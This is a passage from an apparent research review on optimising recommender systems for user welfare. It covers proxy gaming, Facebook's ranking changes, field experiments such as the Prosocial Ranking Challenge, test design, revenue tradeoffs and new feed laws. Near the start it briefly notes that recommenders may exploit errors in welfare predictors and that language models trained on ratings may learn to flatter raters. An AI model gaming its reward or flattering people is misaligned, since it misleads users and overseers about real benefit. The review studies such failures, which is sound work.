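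If the recommender is exploiting errors in the model that predicts user welfare, the predicted scores will differ from new survey answers about the clips it now selects. Testing the model on randomly chosen clips would miss this problem, because its predictions for those clips would look excellent.

New answers can't reveal every problem, because a system can also influence the ratings themselves. If people judge a lesson partly against what they have seen recently, they will rate it higher after several dull ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine an assistant that soothes a user's worries about her health instead of helping her eat better, yet leaves her truly satisfied. They also note that language models trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter the raters.

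### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

An attempt to help users by reducing their viewing can increase it instead. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night viewing. For a week, the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging people to go to bed, showing them to a randomly chosen group of users between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign.

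According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and when those users responded well to the reminders, it learned to show them more. The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect, though more viewing doesn't prove that people were worse off. A platform could keep responses to such messages out of its training data, or at least monitor what the feed shows afterwards.

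### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-known case of producers adapting to a new objective began in January 2018, when Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends. He warned publishers that they might lose reach and promised to keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve wellbeing and that he expected people to spend less time on the site.

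*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. The company's new measure gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, then multiplied the points based on how close the people were.

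According to KVIA, an American television station, staff based the weights on experiments that predicted how many more posts people would write if they received extra feedback. The points therefore reflected how much an interaction encouraged posting rather than whether it did anyone good. A comment with five different words could count as significant, so before the multipliers, ten short insults could earn as many points as 300 likes.

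After Facebook changed its ranking, traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13% lower at BuzzFeed, 12% lower at ABC News and 46% lower at Breitbart than in the previous six months. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while self-care articles and animal stories struggled, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Publishers and parties had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's own researchers also concluded that they were turning to outrage.

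The internal results for users were mixed. Time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts shared by close contacts more meaningful, but in repeated surveys that summer many said their feeds had got worse. Besides the 0.5% rise in people reporting top satisfaction, mentioned earlier, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months.

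That null result doesn't show whether the change was harmless. The holdout group kept the old ranking but read posts by the same publishers and parties as everyone else. If those posts had become angrier, both groups would have suffered, and the comparison could still have shown no difference. Clementson (2026) argues more generally, in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, that ranking changes what is available to everyone because people learn from it which posts spread.

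In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the boost its formula gave to civic and health posts that people further down a chain of reshares would probably share or comment on. Early tests had shown that this limited false content. An internal memo records that Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, so the company was by then protecting the proxy at the expense of the feed's quality.

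### Producers who learn the ranking

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) isolates this kind of adaptation in a simulation. A language model ranked documents in six domains, such as news and retail. In each of 20 rounds, another model rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents to resemble the top 10%. The correlation between this resemblance and independently judged quality fell in every domain, by 0.068 on average. Rewriting towards random targets had much less effect in the three domains where the researchers tried it. Average quality hardly changed in several domains, so the ranking became less informative without the documents necessarily getting worse.

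Creators have to guess what the ranking rewards. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites studies in which some creators thought algorithms favoured provocative content, or even toxic comments, and some adjusted their content to match. A platform can check whether creators are adapting by tracking new posts before ranking them, for example by measuring the share that attack someone.

Creators' adaptation to a ranking can also help users if the ranking rewards quality. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that shows only content above a minimum quality. The promise of an audience motivates creators to make better work, but some viewers are shown items that aren't worth their time. Their attention adds to creators' incentive, which benefits keener viewers.

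### The cost of each remedy

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short planning horizon | Manipulation that takes many steps | Loss of benefits that take time, such as learning |
| Penalty for preference drift | Large shifts away from a baseline | Lower engagement and fewer welcome changes |
| Rotating and held-back surveys | Exploiting errors in one question or model | Fewer answers for training and broken trends |
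| Independent audits | Failures a company misses or hides | Access to private data and clues for people gaming the ranking |

A short horizon would have stopped the recommender from polarising users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, but it would also stop a system from recommending a dull first guitar lesson for the sake of the tenth. A short horizon also fails to prevent clickbait, which attracts users immediately and erodes their trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon will avoid it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes removing only the incentive to gain reward by changing users' preferences, so the system can still respond when they change for other reasons. Its experiments show that preferences can still shift harmfully without that incentive.

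Users can limit drift themselves by deliberately skipping some recommendations. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who do this and finds that they consume less but in some cases end up better off than those who accept everything. This approach relies on users to do the work, and those most strongly drawn to the feed may find it hardest.

A platform can train on some survey questions, judge the system by others, and change the wording from time to time. This reveals when a model has learned to exploit one question, but it requires many answers to the held-back questions. Estimating a satisfaction rate near 50% to within half a percentage point takes about 38,000 answers. Held-back questions also can't detect whether the system has made users easier to please, because those users will answer every question more favourably. The platform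 therefore also needs a comparison group of users kept off the system, though even they see content that producers make for everyone else.

Outside auditors have less reason than a company to protect its preferred metric. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's popular feed, measured how commenting and undesirable activity affected a post's rank. It argues that such findings help creators who don't currently know how the ranking works. The findings are just as useful to people who want to provoke comments, so auditors may do better to publish a ranking's effects on users than instructions for reaching the top.

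## Testing whether users are better off

A recommender can score well on its own welfare measure and still leave users no better off. To find out whether users benefit, a platform has to compare people who use the recommender with similar people who don't. Most research relies on cheaper tests with old logs or simulated users, which can rule out some bad recommenders but can't show that anyone benefits.

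### Replaying old clicks

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) says that offline tests, which use hidden parts of a log, are the dominant method in the field and that live tests are largely out of reach for academics. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of research on matching lists to each user's range of interests, found that 88% of the papers tested their methods offline, 8% ran user studies and only one ran a live experiment.

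Tests that hide an item from a user's viewing log and score a recommender on how highly it ranks that item can reward the wrong system when the objective is welfare. Suppose the hidden item is a streamed quarrel that the user watched and regretted. A recommender gets full marks for ranking the quarrel first and none for ranking a guitar lesson first. Because a welfare objective is supposed to change what people watch, a system that serves it better may score worse against the old log.

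If the old system sometimes showed the guitar lesson and asked viewers about it, we can apply importance weights to their logged answers to estimate the answers a new policy would get. But the log doesn't record the evening our user would have had under the new policy, including when she would have stopped and how she would have felt the next day.

Offline tests are unreliable even on the narrower question of what people like. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked 97 versions of film recommenders in two ways. One ranking used held-out MovieLens ratings, as a normal offline test does, and the other used how interested 51 people said they were in watching a large set of films. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of versions in the same order in both rankings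 minus the share in the opposite order.

For lists of ten films that people were very interested in, the best offline design reached a τ of 0.29. This means the offline ranking and the ranking by people's own judgements agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Two of the best recommenders by people's judgements ranked no higher than 22nd and 23rd in the offline tests. People's interest in a film is also only a forecast of how much they will benefit from it, as the example of the unwatched *Lawrence of Arabia* showed.

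### Simulated users

A simulator can generate responses to recommendations that no real user has seen, so it can reproduce feedback loops that a fixed log cannot. Researchers can use it to check whether a failure such as the polarising strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans found is possible, and to catch it before it reaches anyone. The simulation can't show how common the failure is among real people, because the researchers choose how the simulated users behave.

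Newer simulators use language models to play the users. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 such agents, each with a personality inferred from a real user's history, a daily schedule and a memory. Before acting, an agent considers its mood, tiredness, budget and reason for opening the app. Given equal numbers of films that their real counterparts had and hadn't interacted with, the agents classified 82% correctly. Recommender settings tuned with the simulator also increased engagement on a real service.

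These results show that such agents can predict behaviour. *SimUSER* (2025), an earlier system, compared its agents with 55 real A/B tests whose main metric was the number of pages people visited. Its agents also report how satisfied they are, but matching page visits does not validate those reports. Bougie and colleagues had another language model judge whether their agents seemed human, which is even weaker evidence.

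To validate a simulator for welfare, researchers would have to check whether it predicts which version of a recommender left real people more satisfied in past experiments. Few such experiments exist, and the differences they find are often only a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

### Running a randomised field test

In a randomised field test, researchers randomly assign real users to the new recommender or the current one, then ask both groups the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in their recommender. Researchers outside a platform can run such a test with a browser extension that intercepts and re-orders people's feeds.

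If the new ranker has a side effect, such as a one-second delay, the control group should experience it too. Otherwise the test will partly measure how users react to the delay. The analysis should also keep people in the group they were assigned to, however little they use the app. If it dropped those who gave up on the new ranker, it would compare only the users who liked it enough to keep using it against the full control group.

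A survey before the test makes the comparison more precise. Suppose average wellbeing rises from 60 to 63 points with the new ranker and from 60 to 62 without it. The ranker's estimated effect is one point, since users would have gained the other two anyway, perhaps because the weather improved.

### How many people a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

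n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%.

| Effect to detect | Users per group | Users per group after adjusting for baseline answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 8,900 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between people's answers before and after the test, which multiplies the required number of people by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. All these figures count only people who answer the final survey. If 40% of participants answer it, the researchers have to recruit two and a half times as many.

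Designers should expect small effects. Leaving Facebook for five weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, and a better ranking will probably improve it by less. A test with 500 people per group has only about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The researchers chose three through a contest with expert judges and added two of their own. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election, with a final sample of 9,386 American adults. A browser extension sent the top posts in each person's feed to the researchers' server. The server changed the feed for the treatment groups and returned it unaltered for the control group, with the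 same half-second delay for everyone.

The survey measured polarisation by how warmly people felt towards voters of each party and how comfortable they were having friends in each. The experience index used the Neely Center's four questions about good and bad experiences on a platform. The wellbeing measure was a standard five-item scale with statements such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

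| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Experience | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
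| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The polarisation index fell slightly. One component, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one, narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, though this change was not statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. For comparison, the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. General trust in other people rose a little. News knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and wellbeing did not change significantly.

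The experience index got worse, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes. If they had divided the 5% significance threshold by ten to account for this, then of these two results, only the fall in experience would have remained significant.

The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the decline in experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is upsetting, that posts that contradict people's assumptions are unpleasant, and that strangers' posts may have replaced some that users valued. The team also had little opportunity to test the rankers on users beforehand, according to the project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

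#### Time on the three platforms

Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. The researchers conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best one, even for engagement.

The headline result is less certain than it appears. The public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), defined the main measure as total time on all three platforms and listed differences between platforms as an additional analysis. Total time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

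The published figures may also describe only two of the five rankers. They match the paper's separate results for the two bridging rankers combined to within a thousandth of a minute. On X, a simple average across all five rankers would give a rise of 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. A likely reason is that the statistical model compares people who are equally far into the experiment on the same date, and the control group had the same start date as the bridging rankers. The other three rankers started about a month later.

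#### Pooling and dropouts

The researchers had decided in advance to pool the results from the five rankers. Pooling made the estimates more precise, reducing the standard error for polarisation from about 0.018 for a single ranker to 0.012. The pooled results can show whether changes like these help on average, but a platform choosing one ranker needs the separate results, and the test was too small to tell the rankers apart reliably. For example, the version that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation more than the version that didn't, but the difference was not significant.

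Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey, and only 3,739 of those answered the last one. The early dropouts can't have biased the comparison between treated and control users, because the rankers did not change anyone's feed until at least two weeks after sign-up. Later dropouts could have biased it if one group had lost more of its unhappy users. Stray and colleagues found no sign of this, since the share who answered a later survey differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the groups. The people who stayed may still differ from social media users in general.

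#### Desktop feeds and whole platforms

The extension worked only on desktop computers. Participants averaged about eight and a half minutes of active use a day across the three platforms, but about half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The rankers therefore probably changed only a small part of what many participants saw.

The experiment also left the rest of each platform unchanged. If everyone had the new ranking, users might share different posts and creators would adapt to the new incentives. Stray and colleagues expect these changes to reduce polarisation further. The changes could improve or worsen users' own experience, since publishers responded to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking with angrier posts.

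A platform can test for such effects by giving the new ranker to whole regions or communities. This requires more people because neighbours tend to resemble each other. With m people per community and a correlation of c between their answers, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)c

With 1,000 people in each community, even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the sample.

### Experiments on X and Bluesky

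Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, varied users' exposure to hostile political posts on X. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party and support for political violence, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, their feeds had hostile posts moved down, had hostile posts added near the top, or stayed the same. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

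Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. People also rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in questions inside the feed. Moving hostile posts down reduced anger by 5 points and sadness by 3.7, but did not affect calm or excitement. The emotional differences were no longer significant in a survey after the experiment, when people looked back over the week.

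The study's design partly explains the contrast between the two surveys. In the control group, the question in the feed came just after a hostile post, while in the treated group that post had moved further down. The answers to this question therefore reflect how people reacted moments after reading. Such reactions matter to a hedonist, especially if they recur every day, but they are weak evidence about how someone's week went.

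The larger effect on warmth may be due to heavier use. These participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, whereas those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge actively used it for about three minutes. The estimates are also imprecise. Piccardi and colleagues chose their sample size using a 70-person pilot and expected a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. But the final confidence interval for the group that saw fewer hostile posts ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which implies only about a 50% chance of detecting a 2-degree effect. When the chance of detecting an effect is this low, statistically significant estimates tend to be larger than the true effect.

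Bluesky lets users choose feeds built by outsiders, so researchers don't need to intercept the platform's own feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment there by William Brady and colleagues, published in *Nature*. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,000 users to a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement, or a "diversified" feed that reduced the influence of extreme users.

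Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. People with the diversified feed saw less toxic content and, after the election, said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

Northwestern's descriptions of the diversified feed conflict. The university's news page says the feed made toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from its business school, says the feed only reduced the prominence of the most dominant accounts and did not judge content. A designer who wants to copy the result needs to know which description is right. The researchers also built their own imitation of an engagement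 feed, so a commercial ranker refined over many years might have been more enjoyable.

| | Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Piccardi and colleagues | Bluesky experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,386 | 1,256 | 2,000 |
| Length | Six months | Ten days, including seven with changed feeds | Eight weeks |
| Comparison | Each platform's own ranking | X's own ranking | Chronological and engagement feeds |
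| Social outcome | Slightly less polarisation | Warmer or colder feelings towards the other party | More perceived hostility with the engagement feed |
| User's own welfare | Worse experience, no detected change in wellbeing | Less anger and sadness while scrolling, no significant difference afterwards | More enjoyment than with the engagement feed, after the election |

The last two rows need to stay separate because a public benefit is not necessarily a gain for the user. Add News reduced polarisation but made people's experience worse, and a single "prosocial" score would have hidden that conflict. The experience index also mixes the two, because one of its four questions asks whether people saw content that was "bad for the world". Someone who sees more news might say yes more often without being worse off.

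### Three readings of a null result

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no change in wellbeing, and there are at least three possible explanations.

One possibility is that the rankers had no effect large enough to matter. The estimate was −0.003 with a standard error of 0.019, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.040 to +0.034. That excludes an improvement as large as the 0.06 from leaving Facebook, but not an improvement of 0.03. If the rankers had improved wellbeing by 0.03, a test this precise would have failed to detect it about two times in three.

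The treatment may also have been too weak or aimed at something else. The altered feeds took up only a few minutes a day. Four of the five rankers were meant to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase news knowledge; none was designed mainly to improve wellbeing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's guide for contestants, *Dependent Variables*, states that they did not have to try to affect every outcome. The treatment was strong enough to change people's reported experience, but the null result is weak evidence about the effects of a ranker trained on regret or satisfaction.

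The measure may also be insensitive to changes in the feed, since wellbeing scores depend on many other things. In Piccardi's experiment, people felt less angry while scrolling but did not report feeling calmer over the week. Either the effect faded within hours or people couldn't recall it well enough to report it.

Researchers can plan a test to distinguish between these explanations. To find out whether the treatment is too weak, they can randomly give some users the full change and others half of it. To check the measure, they can pay a third group to leave the app. If the scale doesn't detect a difference even in the group that leaves, it is probably too insensitive to judge a ranker. Before the test, they should also state the smallest effect that would matter. If that is 0.05, the Challenge's interval supports the conclusion that its rankers made no important difference to wellbeing,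 but if it is 0.03, the result is inconclusive.

### A test protocol

Suppose a video platform wants to test a ranker that optimizes for whether users are glad the next day about how they spent their evening. Before showing anyone the new feed, the platform should publish a plan that covers the following points.

1. **Outcomes.** The plan names one primary outcome, such as the answer to "Did you spend your time here well yesterday?", with its exact wording. A wellbeing scale and reports of regret are secondary. Social outcomes such as polarisation go in a separate list, and the platform reports time spent without counting an increase as a benefit to users.
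2. **Sample.** To detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, each group needs about 8,900 final answers if baseline answers have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones. If 40% of people respond, that means about 22,200 participants per group. The estimates should come from a large earlier survey, since small pilots are unreliable.
3. **Duration.** The test runs for six months, with surveys at the start, middle and end. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so a two-week result could reflect novelty.
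4. **Subgroups.** The plan names a few groups in advance, such as teenagers, heavy users and people who already say they use the app too much. In the Challenge, the experience index fell by 0.050 among Democrats and by 0.015 among everyone else, which the overall average concealed. Detecting a difference between two equal halves of the sample takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.
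5. **Dropouts.** The platform surveys everyone it assigned, including people who have stopped using the app. If response rates differ between the groups, it also reports how the result would change if the missing people had answered very favourably or very unfavourably.
6. **Stopping rule.** A platform that checks its results five times and stops at the first significant one raises its risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. The plan should therefore allow one early check, after two months, and end the test then only if there is very strong evidence of harm, such as a p-value below 0.001. Good early results are not a reason to stop.
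7. **Decision.** The platform adopts the ranker if the primary outcome improves significantly and no named subgroup is clearly worse off. If the whole confidence interval lies between −0.03 and +0.03, it concludes that the ranker makes no important difference to that outcome. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond either limit, the platform reports the test as inconclusive and does not describe the ranker as harmless.

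## Weighing welfare gains against engagement and revenue

A company may reject a ranker that passes such a test because people watch fewer videos with it. Before deciding, managers need to know how much viewing would fall and how long the drop would last, since some losses disappear within months.

### Losses that became gains

The effects in two of the company experiments mentioned earlier reversed over time. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time after three weeks but increased it after three months. Facebook's removal of quality terms raised activity after one month but lowered it after two years. This is probably because a short test records clicks on misleading headlines but ends before the loss of trust affects how often people visit.

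Cunningham and colleagues take both later results from books and do not give the size of either effect, which determines how long a company has to wait to make up the initial loss. If a change lowers watch time by 0.5% for six weeks and then raises it by 0.1% permanently, the company needs another 30 weeks to make up the loss. Watch time would be down by 0.18% on average over the first quarter, so a team with quarterly targets would want to undo the change, even though it would recover the lost watch time within nine months.

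Two cases can't show how often improving quality makes up for the engagement or revenue it loses, particularly as companies have more reason to publicise successes. Most platforms represented at Cunningham's workshop gave quality substantial weight in ranking, and participants generally believed that many quality measures increase retention. But platforms also use these measures to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, so the weight they give quality doesn't by itself prove that it increases retention.

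Higher retention doesn't prove that users are much better off either, though a company can learn from it whether it is driving people away. In Kleinberg's model, the user opens the app as long as she expects any benefit at all. In our example, she would return to any of three feeds, which gave her 1, 19 and 37 points of welfare.

### What happens without engagement ranking

Several platforms have tested feeds in roughly chronological order. These tests are a separate comparison, because a chronological feed removes engagement ranking without selecting for welfare. The table shows the results Cunningham and colleagues collected.

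| Experiment | Use of the platform | Content of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time down 3% after ten days and still falling | – |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time down 20% on average over three months | Share of untrustworthy content up 70% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time down 10% on average over three months | Share of untrustworthy content up 20% |
| Twitter, holdout group from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day | "Marginally abusive" posts about 8% more common |

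The comparison groups had each platform's full ranking system, which included terms for quality as well as engagement. The chronological feeds lost many of those terms, so their lower quality doesn't mean that engagement ranking favours good content. Users can also see fewer bad posts even when those posts make up a larger share of their feed. If Twitter users saw 38% fewer posts and the share that was abusive rose by 8%, they saw about a third fewer abusive posts.

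These experiments measured effects only on viewers, while the people who write posts kept responding to the ordinary ranking. If everyone had a chronological feed, frequent posters would gain an advantage, and Moehring and colleagues warn that such feeds encourage spam.

The drop in time spent hurts the company, but it isn't clear whether users gained or lost. Leaving Facebook for five weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations. If the benefit were proportional to time, spending 20% less time on Facebook would improve it by only about 0.012 standard deviations, which almost no test could detect.

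Constantin reports that in September 2026 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, argued against Australia's proposed law by telling journalists that a chronological feed can reduce engagement by as much as 50%, alongside the sharp drop in satisfaction mentioned earlier. Mosseri has an interest in the outcome, and his figure is five times the average fall in time spent on Instagram in 2020. However, "as much as" suggests an extreme case, and engagement may include more than time.

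Mosseri's explanation is that companies, brands and publishers flood a chronological feed. Constantin accepts that this is a problem but replies that Instagram's ranking helped cause it by rewarding professional accounts for posting so much. Constantin also points out that supporters of the law want lower engagement. The drop in satisfaction is therefore the more relevant part of Mosseri's claim, and independent evidence would be most useful there.

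### Does welfare pay for itself?

How welfare gains affect revenue depends partly on how a company makes money. Suppose one video service earns 10 cents in advertising for each hour of viewing, and another charges $10 a month. Each can offer either the original feed from Kleinberg's model or the more moreish one. We assume users watch every evening, and each month 3% leave the original feed and 5% leave the moreish one.

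| Feed | Minutes per evening | Expected months as a user | Total advertising revenue | Total subscription revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63 | 33 | $105 | $333 |
| More moreish | 117 | 20 | $117 | $200 |

The advertising company earns more from the moreish feed, while the subscription company does better with the original. If fewer than 2.7% of users left the original feed each month, the advertising company would prefer the original too. Much of the disagreement over incentives is about numbers like this monthly departure rate, which companies struggle to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues explain that finding the ranking weights that maximise retention takes many large, long experiments, because estimates from ordinary logs mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

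People who think that improving user welfare does not reduce revenue overall can point to the two reversals and to Meta's Reels test, in which high survey ratings and total engagement both rose by about 5%. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the point. Moehring and colleagues conclude from experiments with alternative rankings that the loss of engagement is low to moderate. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the change in total time was too small to distinguish from zero.

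The opposing case starts with incentives at advertising-funded companies, where, according to Moehring and colleagues, product teams benefit from short-term gains in use and investors favour companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Facebook had used quality terms for years when it published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links in 2021 and 2022, yet between 60% and 80% of them failed basic checks, for example because an anonymous account had posted them or the content was copied. Kuaishou's researchers also put watch time ahead of a large cut in "hate" responses.

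Each side is probably right about different changes. The evidence that improving welfare benefits the company mostly concerns things users notice and dislike, such as clickbait and videos that don't match their interests. Removing these can keep people who would otherwise leave. The evidence is much weaker for changes that help people stop watching. In the example, a user who moves from the moreish feed to the original watches 54 fewer minutes of video every evening, and the company recovers the lost advertising revenue only if she remains a user for nearly twice as long.

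A third view is that subscriptions or competition would change the tradeoff between welfare and revenue. A subscription service earns nothing directly from extra minutes of use, but a customer who barely benefits pays as much as one who benefits enormously, so the company has less incentive to help customers once they are sure to stay. The Spotify data give this view modest support, since among the least active subscribers, those who listened to a narrower range of content were more likely to leave. That gives a subscription service a reason to care about what people listen to, although the correlation may not be causal.

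Competition matters if it makes leaving easier. If a rival offered a better feed and 10% of users left the moreish feed each month, the moreish feed would earn only $58.50 per user from advertising, and the original feed would be the better business. But someone who quits TikTok loses touch with the people who stay. Competition is therefore more likely to help on services that people use on their own, such as music and film, than on social networks.

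### Changing the objective or offering a way out

Some lawmakers and experts want users to be able to leave the recommended feed, while others want companies to change what the feed optimises for.

Moehring and colleagues, an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, mostly want the second. In March 2025 they proposed that platforms continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, which is long enough to detect a reversal like YouTube's, publish the overall results, and let independent auditors check them. They also want platforms to publish their ranking weights, their measures of long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge product teams. Outsiders could use the team metrics to see whether a company that advertises a welfare objective still rewards its managers for watch time.

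Under the proposals, minors would get a feed optimised for long-term value by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform knew too little about what benefits them. The group recommends a long-term-value default for all users only outside the United States, because it designed its core proposals around American law. The proposals have no legal force. They would also let companies define long-term value as retention, though outsiders could object if they saw the metric.

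American legislators have more often tried to restrict algorithms or personalisation. Moehring and colleagues counted more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court. Many bills would let users opt out of algorithmic ranking, usually in favour of a chronological feed.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and sets requirements for the design and disclosure of recommenders. TikTok's response shows the limits of letting users turn off personalisation. The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* reports that TikTok's European feeds without personalisation were to show popular local and global videos. A user who switches to such a feed avoids predictions based on her behaviour, but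 a video can be popular without being good for her. The Act also addresses wider risks, such as those to democracy and fundamental rights. Addressing these could lead a platform to change its ranking without making user welfare the objective.

People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes an Irish bill that would ban recommender algorithms for under-18s on video-sharing platforms. Adults would get recommendations based on profiling only if they opted in. The bill would therefore rule out personalised rankers for teenagers, whether the rankers optimise for welfare or engagement.

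#### Australia's new law

Australia's proposal is now law. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The opposition calls the act censorship and has promised to repeal it if elected in 2028.

The draft's feed provisions mainly let users opt out of personalised recommendations. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), the government's announcement of the draft, says platforms must ask new and existing users to choose either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow as their default feed. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the broader duty has a 12-month transition and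 that the government is still consulting on the detailed rules for feeds. The announced choice does not determine the order of posts from followed accounts, so unless the detailed rules do, a platform could still rank those posts by predicted clicks.

Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred a default without algorithmic recommendations. However, asking everyone to choose gives better evidence of what they want than a default does. In Meta's experience with like counts, many people kept whichever default they were given. The weakness of asking is that neither option has to be a feed optimised for users' welfare.

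Other parts of the law relate more directly to the recommender's objective. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that platforms must assess risks in writing every year and flag major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. The government also said that services would have to protect under-18s from addictive features. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), gave the online safety regulator power to demand reports, covering 6 to 24 months, on a service's performance against specified metrics. A regulator could use such a power to ask how many teenagers lose sleep because of an app and whether the number is falling.

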